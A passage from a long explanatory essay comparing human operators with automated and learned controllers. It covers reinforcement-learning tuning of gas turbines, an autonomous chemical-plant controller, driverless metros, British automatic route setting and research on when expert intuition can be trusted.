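where a′ is the best action in the new state and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Schneegaß and Udluft (2013), in *Method for computer-aided control and/or regulation using two neural networks*, patented a way to do this with two networks. The first learns Q from recorded data, and the second learns to pick the action with the highest Q.

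### Avoiding a hundred years of trial and error

Steffen Udluft, one of the inventors, estimated in Siemens' *Maschinenlernen* (2017) that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to produce the data that reinforcement learning normally needed at the time. The program had to learn what to do in every combination of circumstances, and winter conditions occur only once a year. Many of the trials would also have been bad for the turbine.

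The researchers got round this by learning from recordings and using each record many times. On a toy problem in which a canoeist paddles as close as he dares to a waterfall, a standard method, which learns from each observation only once, needed at least ten times as much data as Schneegaß's. For the turbine, he also trained a neural network to simulate the machine, so he could test controllers without risking a real turbine. He used about 78,000 records, half from the minutes around episodes of excessive pulsation and half from normal running. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carries information forward from earlier moments, because the latest readings alone did not determine what the turbine would do next.

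Over 1,000 simulated runs, the best learned controller averaged a reward of 0.86 in the first simulation, against 0.53 for the turbine's existing controller. In the second, it averaged 0.61 against 0.23. These margins are large, but Schneegaß points out that the existing controller had no information about the reward used to score it. In the first simulation, the best learned controllers also gained power by allowing slightly more pulsation.

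Another result is more persuasive because engineers reached a similar conclusion. In the second simulation, the learned controller set two of the controls much further apart than the existing controller did. Meanwhile, the client who had commissioned the work was arriving at a similar idea from physics, and by the time of the thesis it had influenced how real turbines ran.

### Results on real turbines

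Siemens' press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the most direct comparison with an expert. A specialist first set a turbine by hand for the lowest NOx he could get, and then the controller took over. Two minutes later NOx had fallen by 20 percent, according to Hans-Gerd Brummel, who led the development. The controller has to learn on each turbine for a few weeks before it can do this.

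This is good evidence that the expert's setting was not the best available for NOx. Siemens does not report pulsation or efficiency during the test, or how often anyone repeated it. The missing pulsation figure matters because Siemens says in the same release that lower emissions usually shorten a turbine's service life.

*GT Auto Tuner* describes the product that Siemens Energy, formerly Siemens's energy business, now sells, and claims a smaller cut in NOx of about 10 percent. The product is meant to replace seasonal tuning by hand. Five turbines with this type of controller at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai gained up to 3.5 megawatts each and emitted up to 10 percent less NOx, according to a Siemens Energy executive's account in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods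 for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports four turbines and describes the benefits in wording close to the company's own, so it adds little independent evidence.

The extra megawatts are also weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The product has two modules, and the one that raises output uses a physical model of the turbine to calculate the temperature of the gas entering it, because no sensor survives long enough there to measure it. As a turbine ages, its standard controls let this temperature drift down, and the module raises it again. Thermodynamic specialists had worked out the same correction by hand at Jebel Ali, with results that Power Progress calls excellent but slow to produce. For this correction, the software saved the experts' time but did not necessarily improve on their results.

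*DeepThermal* (2021), which comes from outside Siemens, presents a controller for coal-fired power units, whose operators still adjust much of the combustion by experience. Its developers trained it on one to two years of recorded data and tested it on real units. Within about an hour, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.31 to 0.52 percent, depending on the load. That is a useful gain for a unit that already burns its fuel at 90 to 94 percent efficiency. But these are the largest rises over the starting values, and a good operator paying close attention for an hour might have achieved some of the gain too.

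### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of plant controls, has gone further in replacing manual work with software. Its test plant at Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady or the product suffers. Two valves control the heat, one for waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and one for steam, which costs money. Changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. According to a Korean account of the project by Yokogawa, the plant's conventional automation could not cope fully, so operators set the valves by hand.

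The team trained its program on a simulator, which used data from the real plant, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Engineers then checked the program's actions against their own knowledge of the process. At first, operators entered its recommended values themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The program then moved the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, which Yokogawa (2022) counts as 840 hours of autonomous control.

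The first trial lasted 35 winter days, which is a short test for a controller meant to handle the weather. The longer trial that followed is better evidence. The program ran the column for almost a year before the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). According to Jotup's copy of the announcement, *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control, and the product still met its specification.

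Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated programs of the same kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control acid gas removal (Yokogawa, 2025). According to initial results in Turbomachinery Magazine (2025), the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The evaluation was still under way.

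All these figures for Siemens's and Yokogawa's systems come from the makers or their customers and are best treated as unverified. The customers' decisions are some independent evidence, since a chemical company that keeps a controller after watching it for a year presumably finds it useful, but they don't confirm the 40 percent figure. The comparison is also better evidence about this column than about operators in general, because almost anyone would do worse than a machine at tending two valves day and night.

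### What a learned controller may not touch

A learned controller works inside limits that engineers set. Siemens Energy's tuner supplements the turbine's ordinary control system and refines the fuel split. Siemens' *Powering data centers with gas turbines* describes a control hierarchy in which each turbine's own unit controller handles start-up sequences, temperature limits and protection, at a level below any software that optimises the plant.

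Typically, the learned controller can add only a small correction to the standard schedule. Suppose the schedule sends 10 percent of the gas to the pilot flame, and the engineers allow a correction of two percentage points either way. If the controller calculates that the pilot flame should get 6 percent, it still gets 8. The engineers also limit how fast the correction may change. If a sensor fails or the turbine enters conditions that the training data did not cover, the correction fades to zero and the turbine runs on the standard schedule. The learned controller cannot change the settings of the overspeed trip or the other protection systems.

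Limits on single actions are not quite enough, because a series of permitted steps can lead somewhere with no way back. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy turbine that shows this. Its fuel f runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. The humming h, their word for pulsation, follows

h_next = max(2f·h, f/5),

where f is the new fuel level, so above f = 0.5 the humming tends to feed on itself. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 means damage.

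Suppose the controller starts at f = 0.4 with h = 0.08 and raises the fuel at every step. When f reaches 0.85, the humming is 0.98 and the reward is 2.86. If the controller backs off at this point, the humming climbs to 5.7 before it subsides, and the reward never drops below −0.23. If it instead raises the fuel once more, f reaches 0.90, the humming rises to 1.76 and the reward to 3.14, the highest so far. But damage is then unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from there, the humming passes 10 on the fourth step and the reward falls to about −2.

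The proposed remedy is for the program to estimate, before each new action, the worst reward that could follow if a backup controller then took over, and to reject the action if that estimate is too low. The backup can be the plant's existing controller, if it is safe. The method worked in the toy simulation, which is far simpler than a real turbine.

The standard schedule, which serves as the backup, also needs upkeep. If automatic tuning ends the specialist's seasonal visits, nobody may revise the schedule for years, while the turbine ages and the gas supply changes. The controller might then hand back control in very cold weather to a schedule that no longer suits the turbine. An owner who buys such a system should keep paying someone to check the schedule, which reduces the savings. Tight limits may also exclude the best setting.

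### What suppliers say about letting AI act

In 2026, suppliers of plant controls speak cautiously about AI in general while selling some products that act without approval. In POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck*, Koch of Siemens Energy writes that an algorithm that gives a slightly different answer each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a plant. He wants AI tied into conventional control logic, with decisions that operators can trace and verify. In Hospodářské noviny's *Průmyslová AI není chatbot*, Tomáš Froněk, a sales director at Siemens, writes that the same input must give the same output, the model must not fail in unusual conditions, and people must be able to reconstruct why it reached a conclusion.

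A tuning network easily meets the first condition once its training has ended and its settings are fixed. The other two are much harder to meet. Nobody can show by reading a neural network's weights that it will behave well in weather it wasn't trained on, so the limits placed on it matter a great deal. Froněk adds that many industrial AI projects stall after a successful pilot, partly because staff distrust recommendations whose logic they can't see.

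Like a governor, the software at Yokkaichi can move valves without taking final authority from the operator. The suppliers' caution is mostly about who can stop the controller and what takes over when it stops.

### Decisions that stay with people

The reward itself is a human judgement. Schneegaß reports that the team revised the reward formulas several times until they matched the project's goals. Someone had to decide how much pulsation to accept for an extra megawatt, which depends on the price of electricity, the cost of new blades and the date of the next overhaul. Software can find the best setting for a given reward, but it can't learn from the turbine's sensors how the owner should weigh these factors.

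Restarting after a fault is also a job for people, because they must first find out why the turbine stopped. The cause may be something no sensor measures, such as a part that a technician fitted badly the week before. Schneegaß also used only records of the turbine running under load, so a controller trained on them has no examples of starting to learn from.

Suppose an inspection then finds a small crack in a blade during a cold spell, when the grid badly needs power. The engineers could stop the turbine now, or run it at reduced load until the weekend and inspect it again. Few turbines have run with that crack in that place, so there is little data to learn from, and a tuning program can't make this decision. The engineers have to weigh a metallurgist's estimate, experience with similar blades and the likely effects of a power shortage, and their judgement may be wrong.

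Engineers are less likely to keep control of ordinary starts and stops. According to Siemens's article on data centres, one start causes as much wear as 10 to 20 hours of running. Shutting down for six hours overnight therefore saves fuel but may add a net 4 to 14 hours' worth of wear. Software can weigh that wear against fuel and electricity prices, and Siemens's hierarchy gives start and stop decisions to a supervisory controller that manages several turbines.

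### How to make the comparison fair

A fair trial uses the same turbine in the same conditions. The owner could switch the learned controller on and off in alternating blocks of a few hours, tossing a coin to decide which comes first in each pair, so that neither side gets all the mild weather. If the difference in NOx within a pair has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of n pairs has a standard error of 15/√n. If the true reduction is 5 points, the trial needs 36 pairs for that reduction to be twice the standard error. A single two-minute test is far too short unless the effect is very large.

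The expert and the software should also be judged on the same goal. Schneegaß's reference controller lost partly because he scored it on a formula it wasn't designed to satisfy. The expert should know in advance how the trial will weigh NOx, pulsation, efficiency, power and wear, and should have a realistic amount of time to tune the turbine. If he retunes it that morning and still loses, the software has found something he doesn't know. If he loses only to software that readjusts all day, its advantage is continuous adjustment, which may still be worth paying for. The trial should also include conventional automatic tuning, which might deliver much of the same benefit with rules an engineer can read.

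Wear takes longer to show than any trial of this kind lasts. In the meantime, the owner can count the minutes above the pulsation limit, then compare the parts at the next inspection. The record should also include every trip, every return to the standard schedule and every operator intervention, because otherwise a controller that hands over control on all the difficult days will look better than it is.

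Testing the software on the hot-exhaust alarm by switching it on and off would take years, because such alarms are rare. The owner could instead replay 100 alarms on a simulator, say 80 from overheating turbines and 20 from broken sensors, and give operators and software the same readings. Suppose the software misses one overheating turbine and cuts the load needlessly 10 times, while the operators miss four and cut it needlessly twice. If a missed case costs five times as much as a needless cut, the software's errors cost as much as 15 needless cuts and the operators' as much as 22. If a missed case costs twice as much, the totals are 12 for the software and 10 for the operators. The owner has to settle that ratio before the test and should check that the mix of real and false alarms matches the plant's history.

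## Comparing machines with signallers and drivers at running trains

Railways offer a longer comparison between people and machines than gas turbines do, because some metro trains have run without drivers since 1981. Running trains involves driving them, setting their routes through the points and signals, and, when something goes wrong, making a new plan for the affected train and those behind it. Machines do all the driving on some lines and much of the route setting on others, but people still do most of the re-planning.

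### Grades of train automation

The metro industry uses grades of automation, from GoA1 to GoA4, to describe how much of the driving is automatic. The definitions here follow RATP Dev (2024), part of the group that runs the Paris metro.

| Grade | What the machine does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Checks the driver | Drive the train and handle everything else |
| GoA2 | Drives between stations | A driver works the doors, authorises departure, watches the track and deals with the unexpected |
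| GoA3 | Drives the train | An attendant who is not a driver works the doors and deals with the unexpected |
| GoA4 | Handles all operations | Nobody needs to be aboard; a control centre supervises from a distance |

The biggest change comes between GoA2 and GoA3, because from then on nobody has the job of watching the track ahead.

According to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the international association of public transport, sixty cities had at least one GoA4 line at the end of 2023. These lines totalled 2,279 kilometres, up from 205 kilometres in 2000, and made up 11 percent of the world's metro length. RATP Dev thinks the length could double by 2030, according to Railway Pro's *Study*, though RATP Dev makes its money by operating metros abroad. The grade describes what a line can do, which may differ from how it runs. Some operators of GoA4 lines put attendants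 on the trains anyway, according to *Research* by Community of Metros, a group of metros that compare their performance.

### How safe and punctual driverless metros are

Collisions and derailments, the accidents people fear most from a driverless train, are too rare for a simple comparison with staffed trains. STRMTG (2020), the French safety agency for metros, recorded 1,276 incidents in 2019 on the country's metros and part of the Paris regional express network. None was a collision between trains or a derailment, and 83 percent involved passengers falling inside trains, falling between train and platform, or being struck or caught by doors. STRMTG (2021) recorded one collision between trains and five derailments in 2020. With numbers this small, it would take many years to show whether driverless or staffed trains collide less often.

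Lines with and without platform doors differ much more clearly in how often people get on to the track. In 2019 the agency counted 5,431 intrusions on lines without the doors and 24 on lines with them. These totals don't account for traffic, and only ten lines had the doors. But even if those ten lines carried just a tenth of all passengers, the other lines had about 25 times as many intrusions per passenger. Driverless lines usually have platform doors, so part of their good safety record is due to the doors, which would protect a staffed line just as well.

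Lines with and without drivers also fail in different ways. The agency's *Rapport annuel 2024 sur le parc, le trafic et les événements d’exploitation* (Fasquel, 2025) tracks signals passed at danger and excessive speed on lines with drivers, obstacles on the track on lines without them, and how often staff have to go back to manual driving on metros of both kinds. A fair comparison needs to include both kinds of failure, because a driverless train that never misreads a signal may still stop in a tunnel until someone comes to drive it out.

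Singapore publishes punctuality figures for each train line. In July 2026, trains on the driverless Downtown Line ran an average of 4.2 million kilometres between delays, according to Tabla, a local newspaper. Trains on the East-West and North-South lines, which have staff in the cab, averaged 2.02 million and 1.65 million kilometres. These are the two oldest lines, so worn equipment could explain the whole gap.

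The ranking was different a year earlier. At the end of August 2025, the driverless Circle Line averaged 1.245 million kilometres between delays, worse than the North-South Line's 1.648 million, according to *Introducing Monthly Rail Reliability Reports* (2025) from Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA). A single delay that month cut the Downtown Line's figure from 4.13 to 2.76 million, and another cut the North East Line's from 4.26 to 2.14 million. Those falls are consistent with the Downtown Line going from two delays to three and the North East Line from one to two. So few delays are a poor basis for ranking lines, let alone for ranking drivers against machines. The measure also does not include how long each delay lasts, according to LTA's *Rail Service Reliability Performance Jul 2025 to Jun 2026* (2026).

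The broadest study is *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, which used questionnaires and interviews covering 23 metro lines. It found that automation could reduce staff by 30 to 70 percent and that automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, or one every 86 seconds. Limited data suggested that these lines were also more reliable. The findings make it hard to argue that a metro built for automatic driving needs a driver for safety or punctuality, though they don't prove that a machine drives better than a person.

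### Why main lines are harder to automate

UITP counts a railway as a metro only if no other traffic uses its track. Main lines have level crossings, and people walk onto the track between stations, where platform doors can't keep them out. Freight, express and local trains share the line, often with different owners, brakes and equipment. A driverless main line would therefore have to deal with most of the dangers that metros remove in advance.

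A driver is less help against some of these dangers than passengers may imagine. Take the earlier example of a train braking at 0.8 metres per second squared from 40 metres per second. If the driver sees a car on a level crossing 300 metres ahead and brakes instantly, the train still hits it at

v = √(40² − 2 × 0.8 × 300) ≈ 33 metres per second,

or about 120 kilometres an hour. A camera with the same view would do no better. The driver's value lies more in what he does around the collision. He can sound the horn, warn other trains, and find out whether the thump under the cab was a branch or a person. Whoever removes him has to provide for all of that by other means.

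Slow movements are easier because at 5 metres per second the same train stops in about 16 metres, well within sight of a camera. For such movements, Siemens Mobility, Siemens's train and signalling business, offers trains that drive themselves from the depot to their first station and brake if they detect an obstacle.

Automatic driving can also increase other people's workload. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, describes a Dutch simulation involving several kinds of staff. Traffic controllers had more work because information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing software and procedures. The partnership also surveyed 519 European passengers, who readily accepted GoA2 and GoA3 but were much less willing to accept GoA4. Their worries included safety, cyberattacks and the absence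 of staff. A railway could address some of those worries by keeping an attendant aboard, but it would then save much less on wages.

### Automatic route setting in Britain

Since the 1980s, signallers have worked alongside a machine that does their routine work. On British workstations with computer screens, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) reads the timetable, follows each train and sets its route as it approaches, within what the interlocking allows. When trains run late, ARS normally decides which goes first at a junction, and signallers step in when they expect it to choose badly.

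Signallers have to anticipate what Automatic Route Setting (ARS) will do, because it does not show which route it will set next. They can set a route before ARS does, or switch ARS off for one stretch of track. They rarely switch it off altogether, and mostly do so in extreme disruption.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, used a training simulator to test how ARS affects signallers' workload and train punctuality. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, ran the same half-hour of their own timetable three times, in varying order. They ran it once with ARS, once setting every route by hand, and once with automatic routes, a simpler aid that sends every train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. Fifteen minutes into each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their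 workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| | ARS | Automatic routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the platform closed | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Workload afterwards | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Timetable score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Time spent using the trackerball, per 15 minutes | 108 s | 185 s | 389 s |

Signallers with either aid clearly did better than signallers without one, and their scores varied least with ARS. But the difference between ARS and automatic routes was too small to be statistically reliable. Automatic routes, the simpler aid, do not use the timetable, yet they provided about two-thirds of the improvement that ARS did. A railway that cannot afford ARS could get much of the benefit from this far cheaper aid.

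When the platform closed, the signallers' workload doubled under ARS but rose by a third or less in the other two conditions. Some of the extra work came from placing electronic reminders on the screen to stop ARS from sending trains to the closed platform. Even so, their workload stayed lower than it was without ARS.

The researchers deliberately chose a mild disruption, a platform closure, because it needed few phone calls and no special safety rules. In a real failure, such calls and rules can take up much of a signaller's attention. In the group's earlier interviews, signallers said that ARS did not reduce their workload during disruption. The experiment is good evidence that a signaller performs better with ARS than without it, at least in one signal box, but it did not test ARS alone, so it does not show how ARS would perform unattended.

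Lower workload matters for safety as well as comfort. *Human performance in signalling operations* (2020), a study by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), lists workload, experiential knowledge and equipment design among the common factors in the signaller incidents it examined.

### Trust and understanding at the workstation

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 experienced signallers at work in four signalling centres for a second study, *Understanding Is Key*. In each of 24 sessions, a researcher recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds from 4:30 to 6 pm. Most sessions ran smoothly.

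On average the signallers spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring, 11 percent planning, 9 percent intervening and 8 percent communicating. They spent another 22 percent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea. No one left the workstation for as long as three minutes. The signallers differed widely, even though they had nearly the same trains to deal with. The share of time spent intervening ran from 1 to 19 percent, and one signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

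The researchers then asked the signallers to rate 19 statements about ARS, and compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most. The groups differed on seven statements, when about one would be expected by chance. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS and understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The groups did not differ on the statements about its competence. Laboratory studies had usually found that competence and reliability matter most for trust, but Balfe and colleagues suggest that experienced staff using a dependable machine may care more about understanding it.

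One reason to be careful with that finding is that the signallers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. Those who intervened little were also more inclined to agree that ARS gives explicit information on what it is about to do, even though it doesn't announce its next route (they can query it by keyboard). Some of the reported understanding may therefore be confidence. The study also did not measure whether the interventions reduced delays, so we don't know whether the five busiest signallers were right to distrust ARS and were correcting real mistakes, or were getting in the way. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give ARS would need to know this.

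### Two late trains and one junction

ARS is weakest when the timetable no longer fits what is happening, and people find this hard too. For example, an express with 300 passengers and a local train with 200 might both be late and reach a junction together. Beyond it they share one track, which takes the express 10 minutes and the local 16, and they must stay at least three minutes apart.

The express should go first. The local then loses three minutes, or 600 passenger-minutes. If the local goes first, the express follows it all the way and arrives after 19 minutes instead of 10, losing 2,700 passenger-minutes.

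But suppose the local then turns on to a single-track branch. If it gets there three minutes later, an oncoming train with 150 passengers will use the branch first, and the local will have to wait another 12 minutes.

| Plan | Who loses time | Passenger-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Express first | Local, 15 minutes | 3,000 |
| Local first | Express, 9 minutes | 2,700 |
| Express first, oncoming train held | Local and oncoming train, 3 minutes each | 1,050 |

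The best plan needs the agreement of whoever controls the branch, who may be in another control room. It is the best plan only if nobody on the oncoming train has a tight connection. Twenty choices like this one, each with two possible orders, give about a million combinations, and every choice changes which trains meet later.

Optimisation software writes the choices as equations. Let t₁ and t₂ be the times at which two trains enter the shared track, h the minimum gap, and x a number that is 1 if train 1 goes first and 0 if train 2 does. With a very large number M, the rules are

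t₂ ≥ t₁ + h − M(1 − x) and t₁ ≥ t₂ + h − Mx.

When x is 1, the left-hand rule makes train 2 wait, and the other rule has no effect because M is so large. The program looks for the values of x and t that minimise total delay, weighting each train by its passenger numbers or another measure of importance. It saves time by discarding whole groups of plans once it can show that none of them beats the best plan found so far. Given enough time, it can prove that no better plan exists, but the proof applies only to the model, and the trains may have moved by the time it is complete.

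Reinforcement learning does most of the calculation beforehand. A program practises on simulated disruptions, with a penalty for every minute of delay, and can then choose an action almost at once, but without proof that it is the best one. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method also scales poorly, because the number of possible actions grows with the number of trains. The article comes from a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, and its co-authors include staff of Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss railway SBB.

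They propose dividing the network among several programs that exchange messages, much as regional control centres do. In the example, a program with data only from the junction would send the express first and cause 3,000 passenger-minutes of delay, and it would never receive any information about the branch. The messages therefore matter as much as the learning. They also suggest a hierarchy, in which a high-level program decides to relieve one zone by diverting trains and lower-level programs work out which trains to divert. They want human planners' rules built into the software. Finding such methods that work on a full-size network is still a research problem.

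### Sharing the decision with a dispatcher

Mussi and colleagues describe two ways railways are exploring the use of such software. In the more automatic one, the software detects a problem, decides and acts, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities or the delay at which it steps in. In the other, the dispatcher and the software decide together. The software may suggest plans for the dispatcher to check, or check the dispatcher's own plan. The dispatcher can then add information the software lacks, such as a technician's remark on the phone that the points will take an hour to mend rather than the twenty minutes in the system.

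They don't think it is enough for the software to explain its answer, since the dispatcher would have to take the explanation on trust too. They want him to be able to try alternatives and see the results. For example, he could ask what happens if the oncoming train waits, and find the third plan himself.

Whether the dispatcher has time for this depends on the time budget, which ends at what the article calls the last time to decide. If the conflict becomes visible six minutes before the express reaches the junction, and the signal must clear two minutes before the train arrives so that the driver does not brake, the dispatcher has four minutes. That is enough to compare three plans and make a phone call, but with thirty conflicts at once his approval would be little more than a formality. The article sets out a design and a research programme but reports no trial of dispatchers using such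 a system. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far human oversight of these systems is feasible, and that there are still few real examples of people and software learning from each other.

Suppliers are more confident. In September 2026 Michael Peter, the head of Siemens Mobility, said at the Berlin rail fair that AI could help control centres get late trains back on schedule faster and limit the effect on other traffic. dpa-AFX's *KI soll Bahnreisen effizienter und zuverlässiger machen*, which reported the speech, added that German passengers notice little of this so far. Peter gave no measured reduction in delay. Measuring one is difficult because a railway can carry out only one plan for each disruption, so nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. But the railway could replay recorded disruptions on a simulator, as a plant owner could with turbine alarms.

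### Thirty percent more trains and a signal box from 1899

Peter also told Bloomberg that digital signalling and automated driving could let roughly 30 percent more trains use Germany's existing track, by running them closer together and adjusting their movements when there are delays. A line with a train every five minutes could then have one about every 3 minutes 50 seconds. He hopes the extra capacity will restore the buffers that help trains keep to time. But filling every new slot with another train would add no buffers, so passengers cannot have both the full 30 percent increase in trains and all the extra punctuality.

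The German network is a long way from being able to try this. Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany* reports that nearly a fifth of Deutsche Bahn's interlockings are still mechanical. At Mühldorf in Bavaria, staff worked levers and cranks installed in 1899 until the end of 2025. The mechanical interlockings may not handle a fifth of the traffic, but re-planning software cannot set routes through them. Somebody has to pass the new plan to a signaller, who pulls the levers.

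Germany has around 100 types of interlocking, which makes a common digital standard hard to introduce. ETCS, the European system that tells a train how far and how fast it may go, covered only 683 of the German network's more than 33,000 kilometres at the end of 2025. Switzerland has had it across its network since 2018, so the technology is not the obstacle. Track and trains have to change together, and Deutsche Bahn withdrew its ETCS plan in summer 2025 because suppliers could not equip the trains in time and federal money was uncertain. The government has since set aside more than €10 billion for digitising the railway, but Deutsche Bahn still replaces some old interlockings with conventional electronic ones instead of the new standard type. Its chief executive, Evelyn Palla, said at the Berlin fair that rebuilding the network would take years and there were no shortcuts.

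Machines now drive trains on metros built or converted for it, and money probably limits the spread of automatic driving there more than doubts about safety do. The study of 23 lines found that lines able to run unattended cost more to build, although two metros expected a return of 10 to 15 percent a year. On open main lines the obstacles are physical as well as financial. Machines do most of the route setting in normal running on Britain's modern workstations, and they could do the same in Germany as the old signal boxes go. Re-planning would stay difficult even on a fully digital network, because somebody would still have to find out how long a repair will take and decide how long to delay an express so that passengers don't miss their last train home.

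## Judging when an operator's experience can be trusted

When a set of points fails, someone in the control room has to estimate how long the repair will take, usually from experience. Much of the case for leaving decisions to operators depends on such estimates being good. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust experts, but Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus, formed since the 1990s, that expert judgement can be very good but develops only under certain conditions. An owner can check whether a particular job meets those conditions.

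### Knowing without being able to say how

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but can't easily put into words. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied it in the commanders of fire crews, who have too little time to draw up a list of options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how a commander recognised the type of fire from patterns he had built up over more than ten years, and a response came to mind. He imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, he did it, and if he saw a flaw, he changed it or went on to the next idea.

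Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. Researchers later found that military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations decide the same way. In a power station, an operator might see one exhaust thermometer jump while the ones around it stay level, recognise a failed sensor, and think through what would happen if he were wrong. He would then check the turbine's output and leave the load unchanged, without weighing a list of alternatives.

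The best evidence for tacit knowledge comes from nurses who care for newborns in intensive care. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and found a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course for new staff.

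The nurses are the strongest case for experience because they had learned something true that was in no textbook, so no engineer could have written it into a program. Similarly, an operator who has run the same plant for twenty years may know things about it that are missing from the drawings and the sensor data, and the company may lose that knowledge when he retires.

But the same study shows that tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Once the researchers had identified the signs, anyone could learn them, and a hospital could presumably measure some of them with instruments. The experts in studies like Klein's also tend to be people whose colleagues said they were good, so these studies are better evidence of how respected commanders decide than of how often they are right.

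### Reliable cues, and practice with feedback

Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, made his name by studying errors of judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed.

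They accept the economist Herbert Simon's account, in which intuition is simply recognition. A situation provides a cue, the cue brings something back from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. An expert's intuition can then be good only if two conditions hold:

- The setting has reliable cues, meaning stable links between things a person could observe and what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice in that setting, with feedback that is quick and clear.

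Burning buildings and sick babies have reliable cues, but long-term political forecasting apparently does not, since experienced forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The cues don't have to be certain, as poker players can learn which bets are good without ever knowing the next card.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the infection that made his predictions come true. A milder version could happen in a power station. An operator who shuts the turbine down whenever he senses trouble never finds out whether it would have kept running, so he may count every shutdown as a success.

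An operator's confidence is a poor guide, because people can't tell whether an intuition came from real experience or from a loose resemblance. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because their mistakes soon become obvious. Even so, an owner learns more by asking an operator how often he has met the situation and how soon he found out whether he had been right than by asking how sure he is.

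The same operator's judgement will be more reliable on some tasks than on others. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is uneven like this in most professions, so we can't tell from a signaller's thirty years in the job which of his judgements to trust.

### A signaller, a turbine engineer and a grid operator

A signaller who routes trains through the same junctions every day meets both conditions for most of his work. The timetable and the positions of the trains are good guides to the next ten minutes, and he soon sees whether a train had to wait. At 200 trains a shift and 200 shifts a year, he gets 40,000 chances a year to learn.

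However, he sees only the delays on his own screens, and only for the order of trains he chose. In the earlier example of two late trains at a junction, sending the express first looked right locally but delayed the other train on a branch that another control room might run. Even after years at the junction, the signaller would have learned little about the branch unless someone there regularly told him what had happened.

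An engineer who hears a change in a turbine also has a reliable cue, because a worn bearing or a rubbing seal alters the sound. But his feedback is much worse, because he learns whether he was right only if someone opens the machine, and he may never hear about the faults he missed. Suppose he has reported an odd sound 20 times in ten years, and staff looked inside five times and found a fault four times. He will probably remember being right four times out of five, but nobody knows whether he was right the other 15 times.

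Even a fairly unreliable ear can be worth listening to. Say that a fault is developing on one shift in a hundred, that the engineer notices 80 percent of such faults, and that he also hears something odd on 5 percent of ordinary shifts. The chance that there is a fault when he reports one is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. He is wrong most of the time, but an inspection still pays for itself if finding a fault early saves more than about seven times what the inspection costs. The same hunch would be a bad reason to override an automatic trip. How much trust an intuition needs depends on what someone proposes to do because of it.

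Grid operators have had no practice with a kind of collapse that has never happened before. They may still know which power station starts fastest and whom to phone. But their intuition about the collapse itself deserves little trust, and their real skills may lead them to work on the wrong problem. In April 2025, Spanish operators used well-tried measures against oscillations, and those measures raised the voltage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators were misled by their training.

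### Why a formula often beats an expert

An expert with real experience can still be less accurate than a statistical rule. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology in which experts and a rule made the same judgement about people, such as whether they had a throat infection or how long they would stay in a psychiatric hospital. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no real difference in 65. On average the rules were about 10 percent more accurate, and they still did better when the experts were more experienced.

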